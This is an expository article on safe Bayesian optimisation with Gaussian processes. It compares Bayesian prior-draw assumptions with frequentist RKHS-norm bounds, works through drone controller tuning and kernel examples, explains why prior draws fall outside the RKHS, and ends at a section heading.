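# Prior draws and bounded-norm functions: two readings of Gaussian-process safety guarantees

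## The safety function and the two assumptions made about it

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers and statisticians use it to estimate an unknown function from a few noisy measurements because it gives an error bar with every estimate. In safe exploration, an experimenter tests settings of a real machine one after another, and tests a new setting only if the whole error bar there lies on the safe side of a limit. This protects the machine only if the error bars are right, and proving that they are right requires an assumption about the unknown function. The literature uses two such assumptions. Either the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, or it is a fixed function whose size, on a scale that comes with the process, stays below a known number. The two assumptions lead to similar formulas but different guarantees.

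### Tuning a machine without breaking it

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied the method to a small commercial drone. Two numbers, the controller gains, set how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from a target position and to its own velocity. The wrong gains can crash the drone. The on-board controller was proprietary, so the team had no model for predicting which gains would work and had to test them in flight. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and a score combined its errors with its control effort. The search covered 10,000 pairs of gains and started at (−0.4, −0.4), a pair that performed poorly but kept the drone stable. After 30 flights it had found a pair with a fast and smooth response, and no flight had scored below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimiser would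 have started with (0.1, 0.1), where the Gaussian-process model was least certain and the drone was unstable. The experiment shows that the procedure can work on hardware, but not how often it would fail.

The general problem has a set D of inputs x (the gains) and an unknown safety function f that assigns a number to each input. An input is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold that the experimenter picks. The experimenter starts with at least one input known to be safe. Each test of x returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random measurement noise. In the drone flights, f was the performance score itself, but *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) allows several safety functions separate from performance, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle along a robot's path.

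From the measurements so far, the Gaussian-process model yields an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input. The confidence band is the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x), where β is the multiplier. (Several papers use the letter β for the square of the multiplier.) The safe-exploration rule is then:

try x only if μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≥ h

The rule allows a test at x only if the lower edge of the band there is at least h. If the band contains f at every input and after every measurement, then f(x) is also at least h, and no test is unsafe. The band must contain f every time because the rule picks inputs whose lower edges are high, and a band that sometimes fails is especially likely to have failed at one of those.

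This form of the rule is a simplification. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the problem and the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They assumed a known limit L on the slope of f, and certified a new input if the band's lower edge at some already certified input was at least h plus L times the distance between the two inputs. They added that one can drop the slope limit in practice and certify by the band alone, as the drone team did with β = 2.

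No finite number of tests can justify such a band on its own, because f could drop sharply between two pairs of gains that gave good flights. Both assumptions rule out such drops mainly through the kernel.

### The kernel and the prior

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how strongly the values of f at two inputs are related. Formally, it is any symmetric function for which Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for all points xᵢ and weights cᵢ. This condition ensures that variances and squared lengths computed from k are never negative, which a probability distribution and a geometry respectively require, so one kernel can supply both.

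The squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale 1 will serve as the running example:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

The kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.607 when they are 1 apart, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. A test at x = 0 therefore gives almost no information about f(3).

The Gaussian-process prior uses the kernel to define a distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ) is k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Assuming a mean of zero loses no generality, since one can subtract a known mean beforehand. Under the running kernel, each f(x) has standard deviation 1 before any data, so the prior gives about 95% probability to a value between −2 and 2. The correlation between f(0) and f(1) is 0.607, so learning that f(0)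 is exactly 1 moves the expected value of f(1) from 0 to 0.607 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.795. A function sampled from this prior, called a prior draw, is very smooth. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that it has derivatives of every order with probability one.

The prior is already a strong assumption about the machine. Suppose h were −3 and the multiplier 2. The lower edge of the band would start at −2 everywhere, so the rule would certify every input before the first test. Those certificates would come entirely from the assumption that f varies on the scale the kernel fixes.

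In the drone experiment, the team set that scale by judgement. They chose a rougher kernel from the Matérn family, with a length scale of 0.05 for gains that ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, because they believed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance. They set the prior standard deviation at 5% of the starting controller's cost. They advised others to err towards short length scales and large variances, even though this takes more flights.

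### What measurements do to the prior

Take t measurements y = (y₁, …, yₜ) at inputs x₁, …, xₜ, with Gaussian noise of variance s². Conditioning the prior on them gives another Gaussian process, the posterior, with mean and variance

μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ κ(x)

Here K is the t × t matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), I is the identity matrix, and κ(x) is the column of kernel values k(x₁, x), …, k(xₜ, x). Only the first formula contains the readings y. With a fixed kernel, σ therefore depends only on where the tests took place, and a surprising measurement moves the estimate without widening the band.

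For one measurement the matrix is a single number. Let the machine have one gain x, let h = 0 and β = 2, and suppose a test at the known safe setting x = 0 returns y = 1 with noise of standard deviation s = 0.1. Then

μ(x) = exp(−x²/2) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

The lower edge stays above 0 for gains between −0.46 and 0.46, so the rule permits those gains next. Suppose the experimenter tries x = 0.4 and measures 0.9. The matrix K + s²I now has 1.01 on the diagonal and k(0, 0.4) = 0.923 off it, and inverting it gives μ(x) = 1.067·k(x, 0) − 0.084·k(x, 0.4). The permitted interval grows to [−0.62, 0.88].

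| Gain x | μ, one test | σ, one test | Lower edge | μ, two tests | σ, two tests | Lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | 0.58 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 0.12 | 0.92 | −1.71 |

At x = 0.8 the estimate barely changes between the two stages, from 0.72 to 0.70. The gain becomes permissible because σ falls from 0.69 to 0.27. This kind of exploration reduces σ just beyond the edge of the certified region, and the kernel determines how far from each tested point the reduction extends.

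### The space of functions that the kernel generates

The same kernel also generates a space of functions with no probability in it. Fix the second argument of k at a point z, and what remains is an ordinary function of x, written k(·, z). Call it a kernel slice. For the running kernel it is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 centred at z. Now form weighted sums of slices, f = Σᵢ cᵢ k(·, zᵢ), with any finite number of terms and weights of either sign. The size of such a sum is its norm ‖f‖, defined by

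‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of these sums and the limits of all sequences of them whose members get arbitrarily close to one another in this norm. The norm of a limit function is the limit of the norms of the sums in its sequence. This extended norm is called the RKHS norm.

A single bump has norm 1. The sum of two bumps, at 0 and at 1, has norm √(2 + 2 × 0.607) = 1.79 and a peak of 1.76. The difference of the same two bumps has norm √(2 − 2 × 0.607) = 0.89 and a peak of 0.56. Per unit of height, the sum has norm 1.02 and the difference has norm 1.59. The difference has the larger norm per unit of height because it changes from positive to negative within a short distance. The norm grows with both height and roughness, and the kernel determines what counts as rough.

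For f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, zᵢ) and g = Σⱼ bⱼ k(·, wⱼ), the inner product behind this norm is ⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ k(zᵢ, wⱼ). The word "reproducing" refers to the fact that the inner product of f with the slice k(·, x) is f(x). Therefore |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x), which simplifies to |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ for the running kernel, where k(x, x) = 1. A function of norm at most 2 always stays between −2 and 2, whereas a prior draw stays in that range at any one input with probability about 95%.

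The norm ball of radius B is the set of all functions in the RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ B. Berkenkamp and colleagues use B to bound the norm in their 2016 analysis, while Sui and colleagues use it to bound the squared norm.

### Why one formula serves both

Kernel ridge regression is a way to fit a function to data that involves no prior. It selects the function in the RKHS that minimises

(1/t) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

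The first term penalises misfit and the second penalises size, with a constant λ > 0 to set the balance. The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, yet the answer is always a weighted sum of the t slices at the tested inputs. Any part of f that is orthogonal to those slices leaves the values f(x₁), …, f(xₜ) unchanged, so it cannot improve the fit and only adds norm. What remains is an ordinary minimisation over t weights, and its solution is

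κ(x)ᵀ (K + tλI)⁻¹ y

With λ = s²/t, this is the same formula as the posterior mean. In the one-test example, among the multiples a·k(·, 0) of a single bump, the expression (a − 1)² + 0.01a² is smallest at a = 1/1.01, which matches the factor from the Gaussian calculation.

Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior standard deviation also has a meaning that doesn't require f to be random. When the measurements have no noise, σ(x) is the largest error the estimate can make at x for any function of norm at most 1. A similar identity holds with noise, for a kernel that includes the noise. So someone who rejects a random f can still compute μ and σ and interpret σ in terms of error.

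The posterior mean is always a finite sum of kernel slices, so it belongs to the RKHS whatever the safety function f is, and its membership is no evidence that f belongs too. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, describe the RKHS as the completion of the set of all possible posterior means.

### Two assumptions, two guarantees

An engineer can compute μ, σ and the band without deciding what sort of thing f is. The decision comes when someone claims that the band contains f. Let E be the event that it does so throughout:

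E: |f(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ βₜ·σₜ₋₁(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1

The subscript t − 1 means that μ and σ use the first t − 1 measurements, and the multiplier βₜ may change as measurements accumulate. Let δ be the failure probability the engineer tolerates, say 0.05. Srinivas and colleagues treated both assumptions in one paper, for an optimisation algorithm with no safety limit.

On the Bayesian reading, f is a draw from the Gaussian-process prior with kernel k, and the noise is independent Gaussian with variance s². Both are random, and the guarantee is

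P over f and ε together: P(E) ≥ 1 − δ

On the frequentist reading, f is a fixed function in the norm ball of radius B. Only the noise is random, and the guarantee is

for every f with ‖f‖ ≤ B, P over ε alone: P(E) ≥ 1 − δ

The 2016 analysis by Berkenkamp and colleagues requires only that the noise be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian of known scale. It makes no probabilistic assumption about the function, which could be any function whose norm is within the bound, even one chosen by an adversary. The two statements use different multipliers and are proved by different arguments.

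The Bayesian probability averages over prior draws, so failures can be concentrated in a few of them. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee would hold even if the band always failed for one draw in twenty and never for the other nineteen. The frequentist guarantee rules this out inside the ball, where the band can fail for any given function in at most 5% of possible noise sequences. It doesn't cover functions outside the ball.

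There was only one drone, with one safety function. A Bayesian 95% refers to a population of functions distributed according to the prior, and this drone's function is assumed to be a sample from it. The engineer has to believe that the prior describes that population, including its variance and length scale. A frequentist 95% refers to repetitions of the whole series of flights on the same drone with fresh noise. For this, the engineer needs a number B that the norm of the drone's function does not exceed, rather than a population of functions.

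Without its subscripts, the guarantee looks the same under both readings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f lies in the band for all inputs and times simultaneously. Only the accompanying conditions, that f belongs to the RKHS and that an upper bound on its norm is known, show that this is the frequentist reading. An engineer cannot make both assumptions for extra safety, because when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the running kernel on any interval, a prior draw lies outside it with probability one. No function can then be both a typical draw and a member of the ball.

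## Why draws from a Gaussian process fall outside its own function space

A prior draw and a function from the RKHS can look alike on a plot. Under the running kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), both have derivatives of every order, and both are infinite sums of the same basis functions. They differ only in their coefficients. The squares of an RKHS function's coefficients add up to a finite number. A draw's coefficients are independent standard normal numbers, which do not shrink along the sum, so their squares add up to infinity.

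### One basis, two kinds of coefficients

For the running kernel, the basis comes from ordinary algebra. Since −(x − x′)²/2 = −x²/2 − x′²/2 + xx′, the kernel is the product of exp(−x²/2), exp(−x′²/2) and exp(xx′). Writing exp(xx′) as a power series gives

k(x, x′) = Σₙ eₙ(x) eₙ(x′), where eₙ(x) = exp(−x²/2) · xⁿ/√(n!) and n = 0, 1, 2, …

On any interval, the functions eₙ form an orthonormal basis of the RKHS: each has norm 1, and any two have inner product 0. The RKHS consists of the functions

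f = Σₙ aₙ eₙ with Σₙ aₙ² < ∞, and ‖f‖² = Σₙ aₙ²

A prior draw F has random coefficients in the same basis:

F = Σₙ Zₙ eₙ, where Z₀, Z₁, … are independent standard normal numbers

Because the Zₙ are independent with variance 1, the covariance of F(x) and F(x′) is Σₙ eₙ(x) eₙ(x′), which equals k(x, x′), as required.

The first m terms of F sum to an RKHS function with squared norm Z₀² + … + Zₘ₋₁². Each square has mean 1, so the expected squared norm is m, which grows without limit as more terms are included.

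The values of F settle much sooner. Term n contributes exp(−1)/n! to the variance of F(1). The first six terms together contribute 99.94% of this variance and have an expected squared norm of 6. The remaining terms contribute the other 0.06%, which is too little to see on a plot, but their expected squared norm is infinite.

Few kernels factor this neatly. For a continuous kernel on a closed, bounded domain, the general method is to solve

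∫ k(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) dx′ = λᵢ φᵢ(x)

for functions φᵢ, scaled so that ∫ φᵢ² = 1, and positive numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. The φᵢ are the eigenfunctions of the kernel and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues (unrelated to the constant λ in kernel ridge regression). By Mercer's theorem of 1909, k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′), so the functions √λᵢ φᵢ do the work that eₙ did above:

- RKHS function: f = Σᵢ aᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ with Σᵢ aᵢ² < ∞
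- prior draw: F = Σᵢ Zᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ with independent standard normal Zᵢ

The formula for the draw is the Karhunen–Loève expansion. Kanagawa and colleagues derive it by matching each kernel slice k(·, x) with the random number F(x). The inner product of two slices then equals the covariance of the two random numbers, so an orthonormal basis of the RKHS corresponds to independent standard normal numbers. Weighting some parts of the domain more heavily in the integral would change the basis but not the kernel or its RKHS.

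### From an infinite average to probability zero

Kanagawa and colleagues call the calculation of the expected squared norm a heuristic, not a proof. The expansion converges to F in mean square at each input, which is weaker than convergence in the RKHS norm. Functions can converge at every input to a limit with a small norm even while their own norms diverge. One example uses a norm whose square is the integral of the squared slope. The functions sin(j²x)/j converge to the zero function as j grows, because their height is at most 1/j. Their slopes reach j, so their norms diverge, but the zero function has norm 0.

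Even an infinite expected squared norm would not prove that draws fall outside the function space, because a random quantity can always be finite and still have an infinite mean. An example is the payout of a game that pays 2ʲ pounds with probability 2⁻ʲ, for j = 1, 2, 3, ….

By the law of large numbers, a draw F lies outside the RKHS with probability one. If F were in the RKHS, then F = Σᵢ aᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ for some coefficients whose squares have a finite sum. Multiplying by φᵢ and integrating gives aᵢ = (1/√λᵢ) ∫ F(x) φᵢ(x) dx. Kanagawa and colleagues show that Zᵢ equals the same expression, so aᵢ = Zᵢ and Σᵢ Zᵢ² would have to be finite. But the average of Z₁², …, Zₘ² tends to 1 with probability one, so their sum grows like m.

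Parzen stated this result in 1961 and Kallianpur proved it in 1970. Driscoll in 1973, and Lukić and Beder in 2001, extended it to a test for any other RKHS one might propose as a home for the draws. Let H be the candidate space, with its own kernel and norm, and let e₁, e₂, … be an orthonormal basis of the RKHS of the prior's kernel k. The test is whether H contains that RKHS and

Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖² < ∞, with the norm of H

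This is the Hilbert–Schmidt condition. If it holds, draws lie in H with probability one (after a technical adjustment that leaves every F(x) unchanged with probability one), and otherwise they lie in H with probability zero. The result is called a "zero-one law" because no value in between is possible. This follows from the expansions, because whether an infinite sum converges does not depend on any finite number of its terms, and an event that no finite number of independent random numbers can influence has probability 0 or 1.

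If H is the RKHS of k itself, every eᵢ has norm 1, so the sum equals the number of basis functions and is finite only when the RKHS is finite-dimensional. This exception includes simple parametric models, although Steinwart (2026), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?*, remarks that it covers basically no case of interest. With k(x, x′) = xx′, for example, a draw is a straight line F(x) = wx with a standard normal slope w, and its norm is |w|. The norm ball of radius 2 contains 95% of the draws. For a kernel with three basis functions, such as one for quadratic curves in a single gain, the ball would need a radius of 2.8 to contain the same share. In models like these, one function can satisfy both assumptions.

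### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is the standard example in which the difference is visible to the eye. Its kernel on the interval [0, 1] is k(x, x′) = min(x, x′). A draw starts at 0 and moves by independent Gaussian steps, and the change over a stretch of length l has variance l. The RKHS consists of the functions that start at 0 and have a slope f′ with a finite squared integral, and the norm is

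‖f‖² = ∫ f′(x)² dx

The line f(x) = x has norm 1. The function √x is continuous but lies outside the RKHS, because its squared slope is 1/(4x), whose integral from 0 is infinite.

If we divide [0, 1] into n equal steps, a draw's change over one step has standard deviation 1/√n, so its average slope over that step has standard deviation √n. The slopes are typically around 10 with 100 steps and around 100 with 10,000 steps. Because they keep growing as the steps shrink, the draw has no derivative to square and integrate.

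Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the integral of f′ shows that any f in the RKHS satisfies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·√|x − x′|. Karvonen (2021) recalls in *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes* that a Brownian draw satisfies a bound of the form C·|x − x′|ᵃ for every exponent a below 1/2, but not for a = 1/2. The draw therefore has no finite RKHS norm.

The eigenfunctions of this kernel are √2·sin((i − ½)πx), with eigenvalues 1/((i − ½)²π²). The first ten terms of the Karhunen–Loève expansion carry 98% of the variance, averaged over the interval. Draws from Brownian motion and from the running kernel fall outside their function spaces for the same reason. Their expansions have infinitely many small terms, whose random coefficients stay the same typical size. These terms make Brownian paths jagged, but under the running kernel they are so small that draws stay smooth.

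### What a finite number of values reveals

No experimenter observes infinitely many coefficients. There is, however, a version of the result for n exact, noise-free values y = (y₁, …, yₙ) at n different inputs. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through these values, the one with the smallest norm is again a weighted sum of the slices at the tested inputs. Its weights are K⁻¹y, and its squared norm is

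yᵀK⁻¹y

If the smallest squared norm among functions that fit the data exceeds B², no function in the norm ball of radius B fits them. With the running kernel and inputs 0 and 1, the values (1, 1) give a smallest squared norm of 1.24. The values (1, −1) give 5.08, or a norm of 2.25, which rules out B = 2.

When y comes from a prior draw, it is Gaussian with covariance K. Multiplying y by an inverse square root of K gives n independent standard normal variables, and yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of their squares. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom and mean n, whatever the kernel and inputs, as long as K is invertible. The table gives the probability that a draw's values are still compatible with a given B.

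| Number of exact values | B = 2 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.80 |
| 50 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 |

A larger B only delays the conflict, since the smallest norm that fits grows like √n. A confidence band computed with B = 2 could still contain such a draw, even though the assumption behind the band is false.

The growth is easier to follow one measurement at a time. Karvonen (2021), in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model*, uses the identity

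yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² / σ²ᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)

where μᵢ₋₁ and σᵢ₋₁ are the posterior mean and standard deviation after the first i − 1 values. Each new value adds the square of its prediction error, measured in posterior standard deviations. For a prior draw these standardised errors are independent standard normal numbers, so every value adds 1 on average. Even a test right next to an earlier one adds 1 on average, because σ is small there and small errors count for more. With an exact value at 0, the running kernel gives σ = 0.01 at x = 0.01. A value there that misses its prediction by only 0.02 adds 4 to the squared norm, which is the entire allowance of B = 2.

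That last example shows why the conflict is hard to detect on a real machine. Suppose the measurement noise has standard deviation 0.1, as in the one-gain example, and an engineer tests 20 evenly spaced gains between 0 and 1 under the running kernel. Only three of the 20 eigenvalues of K exceed the noise variance of 0.01. Noise swamps the other 17 components, which are the ones that would push the norm past any reasonable B. So 20 noisy measurements of a prior draw would rarely be enough to refute B = 2, although 20 exact values almost certainly would be.

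The norm grows even faster if the model's kernel is smoother than the kernel that generated the data. Karvonen's analysis of the scale parameter covers the Matérn family, in which a number α > 0 sets the smoothness. Suppose the data come from a draw with smoothness α₀, the model uses α ≥ α₀, and the N inputs fill the d-dimensional unit cube evenly. The expected squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, with K computed from the model's kernel, then grows like N raised to the power 1 + 2(α − α₀)/d. In one dimension, with α₀ = 1/2 and α = 3/2, the power is 3, so ten times as many values give roughly a thousand times the squared norm.

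### Larger spaces that do hold the draws

A rougher kernel generates a larger RKHS, and the zero-one law leaves open whether some larger RKHS contains the draws. The most direct construction moves part of each eigenvalue from the basis function to the coefficient. Choose a power θ between 0 and 1, and let the space Hᶿ have the orthonormal basis λᵢ^(θ/2) φᵢ. With θ = 1 this is the original RKHS, and smaller θ gives larger spaces. In the new basis the draw has coefficients

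Zᵢ · λᵢ^((1−θ)/2), whose squares have the expected sum Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−θ)

Because the eigenvalues shrink towards 0, this sum can be finite. If it is, the draw lies in Hᶿ with probability one, since a sum of squares with a finite mean is finite with probability one. If the sum is infinite, the draw lies in Hᶿ with probability zero. Kanagawa and colleagues call Hᶿ a powered RKHS and credit this result to a 2019 paper by Steinwart.

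θ also cannot be too small. For Hᶿ to be an RKHS, Σᵢ λᵢ^θ φᵢ(x)² must be finite at every x; otherwise its kernel would be infinite somewhere. This can conflict with the requirement that draws lie in Hᶿ, which limits how large θ can be. For example, a kernel for periodic functions on [0, 1] can have sines and cosines as eigenfunctions and eigenvalues that shrink like i^(−2q). The kernel of Hᶿ is then finite if θ > 1/(2q), and the draws lie in Hᶿ if θ < 1 − 1/(2q). Any θ between 1/4 and 3/4 satisfies both conditions when q = 2, but no θ does when q = 1.

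For a Matérn kernel, draws from the Gaussian process are rougher than functions in the RKHS by d/2 derivatives, where d is the input dimension, so the difference grows with d. A function has Sobolev order r if its derivatives up to order r are square-integrable; for fractional r, the definition uses the Fourier transform. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness α consists of the functions of order α + d/2, while the draws have every order below α but not α itself.

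A Sobolev space is an RKHS only if its order exceeds d/2, because functions in a space of lower order need not have a well-defined value at each point. So a Sobolev space that is an RKHS and contains the draws must have an order between d/2 and α.

| Kernel | Inputs d | Order of RKHS functions | Order of draws | Sobolev orders that are an RKHS and hold the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, α = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | below 1/2 | none |
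| Matérn, α = 3/2 | 1 | 2 | below 3/2 | between 1/2 and 3/2 |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | 2 | 5/2 | below 3/2 | between 1 and 3/2 |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | 3 | 3 | below 3/2 | none |
| Matérn, α = 5/2 | 3 | 4 | below 5/2 | between 3/2 and 5/2 |

The gap of d/2 also occurs outside flat domains. *Beyond ReLU* (2025), which studies the kernels of very wide neural networks, proves the same gap for a class of kernels on a sphere and shows that it cannot be smaller.

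The eigenvalues of the squared-exponential kernel, by contrast, shrink faster than any power of i, so Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−θ) is finite for every θ below 1. The draws therefore lie in every Hᶿ short of the RKHS itself, and in this sense the gap is arbitrarily small. However, their expected squared norm in Hᶿ tends to infinity as θ approaches 1. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected squared norm is about 14 for θ = 0.9 and about 144 for θ = 0.99.

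Karvonen's work on small sample spaces shows that, among the RKHSs made by reweighting the kernel's terms, there is no smallest one containing the draws that we could use as the function space. Instead of using a single power θ, Karvonen multiplies each term eₙ(x)eₙ(x′) of the kernel by its own weight wₙ. As long as the new kernel is finite and continuous, the draws lie in its RKHS if Σₙ 1/wₙ is finite, and outside it if the sum is infinite. For the running kernel, weights wₙ = n² are enough and wₙ = n are not. Weights n·(log n)² also suffice and give a smaller space than n². An even smaller space that contains the draws can always be found, because for any convergent series there is another that converges more slowly.

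### Kernels whose draws lie in no RKHS

The table has "none" in the last column twice, which leaves open whether an RKHS that is not a Sobolev space could contain the draws. The zero-one law does not answer this, because it tests one candidate space at a time. Steinwart, in the version of 12 February 2026, proves that for a Matérn kernel of smoothness α on a bounded domain with non-empty interior in d dimensions, an RKHS containing the draws exists if and only if α > d/2. So none exists for α = 1/2 in one dimension or for α = 3/2 in three dimensions. Brownian motion, which resembles the Matérn case with α = 1/2, also has none.

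Steinwart shows that if draws lie in some RKHS of bounded functions with positive probability, then the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues, Σᵢ √λᵢ, must be finite. For Brownian motion, √λᵢ = 1/((i − ½)π), and the sum diverges logarithmically. For a Matérn kernel, the eigenvalues shrink like i^(−(2α+d)/d), so their square roots shrink like i^(−(α/d + 1/2)). Their sum is finite exactly when α/d + 1/2 > 1, that is, when α > d/2. The same condition is necessary for an RKHS with unbounded functions, because its functions are bounded on some part of the domain and the argument applies there.

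*Convergence Rates for Realizations of Gaussian Random Variables* (2025) gives an error bound for approximating Matérn draws from n well-chosen points in the unit cube. The bound tends to 0 only if the Sobolev order of the RKHS exceeds d, which again means α > d/2.

Changing to a rougher kernel can give a draw a finite norm, so that a norm bound can apply to it. For an engineer with three controller gains and a Matérn prior with α = 3/2, however, no kernel gives the draws a finite norm. With two gains, as in the drone flights, such a kernel exists when α > 1, so α = 3/2 is enough.

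Whether any norm bound could describe a prior's draws depends on the form of the kernel as well as its smoothness. Many implementations multiply one-dimensional kernels together, one for each input. Steinwart shows that some RKHS of bounded functions contains the draws from such a product kernel if and only if the RKHS of the one-dimensional kernel has Sobolev order above 1, regardless of the number of inputs. A product of three one-dimensional Matérn kernels with α = 3/2 meets this condition, since each has an RKHS of order 2. But no RKHS of bounded functions contains the draws from the ordinary three-dimensional Matérn kernel with the same α.

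### RKHS functions close to every draw

A draw from the prior lies in the RKHS with probability zero, but RKHS functions can still come arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 is rational with probability zero, yet there are rational numbers within any distance of it. Karvonen cites a classical theorem on the support of the prior, which is the set of continuous functions f such that, for every ε > 0, a draw has a positive chance of staying within ε of f over the whole domain. By this theorem, the support consists of all functions that RKHS functions can approximate to any accuracy in maximum distance. For squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on a closed, bounded domain, these are all the continuous functions. Every continuous draw therefore has RKHS functions within any distance of it, and there is a positive chance that a draw falls within any given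 distance of a particular RKHS function.

Taken alone, this is weak reassurance, because it holds equally for Brownian-like draws and for very smooth ones. What matters is how large a norm the approximation requires. Cutting off the expansion of a draw after m terms gives an approximating function with a norm of about √m, and the size of the omitted terms depends on the kernel:

- Under the running kernel on [−1, 1], four terms leave an error with standard deviation of at most 0.14. Ten terms leave at most 0.0003, with a norm of about 3.
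- For Brownian motion on [0, 1], ten terms leave a root-mean-square error of 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,000 terms and a norm of about 32.

On a short interval, it is thus a reasonable approximation to treat a squared-exponential draw as an RKHS function of moderate norm plus a tiny remainder. For a Brownian draw, the remainder is small only if the norm is large.

Approximation also resolves an apparent contradiction between two theorems about prediction error. Suppose the true function has Sobolev order ρ, and the model uses a Matérn kernel with smoothness α. Van der Vaart and van Zanten showed in 2011 that the squared error of Gaussian-process regression, averaged over inputs, shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2 min(α, ρ)/(2α + d)) with n noisy measurements. The best choice is α = ρ, which gives n^(−2ρ/(2ρ + d)), and no method can achieve a faster rate for all functions of that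 order. But with α = ρ the RKHS has order ρ + d/2, so the true function can lie outside it. The posterior mean always lies inside and is smoother than the function it estimates. Fischer and Steinwart reached the same rate in 2020 for kernel ridge regression, without a prior and with a true function outside the RKHS. Their theorem requires the ridge constant λ to shrink like n^(−(2α + d)/(2ρ + d)). At α = ρ this is 1/n, which, as Kanagawa and colleagues point out, fits the choice λ = s²/n that makes the ridge estimate equal to the posterior mean. As measurements accumulate, the penalty on the norm weakens, and the estimate can follow a function of infinite norm ever more closely. Both theorems assume randomly chosen inputs and bound an error averaged over the domain. A safety certificate needs more, because the band must contain f at every input that the exploration rule picks.

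## What a bound on the RKHS norm commits one to

An engineer who adopts the frequentist reading claims that the safety function f belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel and has norm at most B. Neither claim is stated in terms of gains, forces or crashes, so to judge them the engineer has to translate them into limits on how high f can be, how fast it can fall and what shapes it can take.

### Height and slope

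In the norm ball, the limit on |f(x)| that follows from the reproducing property becomes the height bound:

|f(x)| ≤ B·√k(x, x)

The difference f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x′). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B·d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

The kernel distance d(x, x′) is the norm of the difference between the two slices. For the running kernel, it is √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2)) when the inputs are a distance r apart. This never exceeds r, because 1 − exp(−u) ≤ u. B is therefore also a Lipschitz constant for f, meaning that f changes by at most B per unit change in x. With a length scale of ℓ instead of 1, the constant is B/ℓ.

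The kernel distance also never exceeds √2, so with B = 2 any two values of f differ by at most 2.83, whereas the height bound alone would allow a difference of 4. The norm bound limits the derivatives of f too. Kanagawa and colleagues note that a derivative of f at a point is an inner product of f with a fixed RKHS function, whose squared norm is a derivative of the kernel. For the running kernel, the slope is at most B and the second derivative at most 1.73B.

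The original SafeOpt analysis by Sui and colleagues needed both a norm bound and a separate slope limit L. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) drops L and certifies a new input if the band's lower edge at a certified input is at least h plus B times the kernel distance between the two inputs. If h = 0, B = 2 and f(0) is known to be exactly 1, this rule certifies inputs up to 0.52 away from 0.

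With a rough kernel, a bound on the RKHS norm does not give a Lipschitz constant. For the Matérn kernel with α = 1/2 and length scale 1, which is exp(−r) in one dimension, the kernel distance is about √(2r) when r is small. At r = 0.01 it is 0.14, or 14 times r, and this ratio grows without limit as r shrinks.

### The prior's standard deviation as a worst case

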